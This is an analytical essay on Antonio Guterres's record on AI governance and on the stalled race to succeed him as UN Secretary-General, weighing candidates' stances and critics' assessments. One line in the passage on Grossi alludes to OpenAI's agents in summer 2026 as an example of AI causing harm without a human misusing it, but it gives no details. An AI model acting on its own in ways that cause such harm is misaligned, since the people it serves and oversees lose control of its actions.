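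Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told AP that a vacuum at the top of the UN was becoming more credible by the day. The Charter has no rule for one, according to Massoud's *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (2026). *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials were considering appointing an acting chief or extending Guterres's term. The Assembly set a precedent for an extension in 1950, when it kept the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, in office for three more years after the Soviet Union had blocked his reappointment in the Council. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, so an extension would be a poor way to build support for an AI framework.

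Receiving a prize in Doha on 5 December, Guterres said the Council was "paralysed" by divisions among the big powers. He also said the next Secretary-General must be independent of them, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026). Independence is harder for a candidate than for a departing Secretary-General, because any of the five permanent members can end a candidacy.

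Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General* finds that Grossi has offered relatively little on how to govern AI and talks about technology mostly as a means of modernising the UN. Among the leading candidates, he might still seem the natural choice for supporters of strong oversight, because Guterres once favoured an AI agency modelled on the one Grossi runs. But the article quotes Grossi calling AI "in and by itself neutral". A neutral tool becomes dangerous only when someone uses it badly, and that does not describe what happened with OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

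Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile who was still in the race in July, has a clearer record on regulation. In 2021, when she was UN human rights chief, her office recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and suspending the sale and use of high-risk systems. Grynspan's best-known connection with AI is UNCTAD's 2025 report on AI and development, but an agency's report is weaker evidence of what she would do as Secretary-General than a position she took herself.

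### How others have judged his record

The most favorable assessment comes from five writers at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write that under Guterres the UN became a leading force in AI governance based on human rights. They credit his Advisory Body with moving the discussion from principles to institutions and want his successor to build on the Panel's findings and the initiatives Guterres announced in Geneva.

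Much of that is fair, but they credit his tenure with other people's work. UNESCO's members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, and Bachelet's office wrote the human rights report. The group had also submitted a plan to the Advisory Body, including an international panel on AI, so it was judging a project it had helped to shape. Hickok and colleagues wrote on 11 November that the expert talks on autonomous weapons were still advancing towards a binding instrument, but ten days later governments declined to promise one.

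In a less flattering assessment for Envoy, Colum Lynch says he thinks Guterres took up AI partly because he had little room to mediate in wars. If so, his achievements on AI look smaller beside the wars he could not stop. Lynch may be right about Guterres's motives, but they do not determine whether the institutions are any good.

Critics of the UN's work on AI have mostly targeted the institutions rather than Guterres himself, and they contradict one another. The Trump administration objects mainly to where his requests might lead, which it fears is UN control of AI. PassBlue complains that what he had obtained gave the UN no oversight of the companies. The Center on International Cooperation, which is friendlier, calls the UN's AI processes "still-young" and suggests that work by smaller groups of countries might eventually come together there.

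World leaders gave Guterres a long standing ovation after his final address, according to Gulf News' *‘Your power isn’t so super’* (2026). The applause was more for him than for his AI proposals, which Trump rejected from the same podium later that morning. In Bridgetown, Guterres said that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were "not adequately equipped" for the shift of power to a few companies and individuals. When an interviewer in Doha asked for his greatest regret, he named governments' failure to act on climate change in time and did not mention AI.
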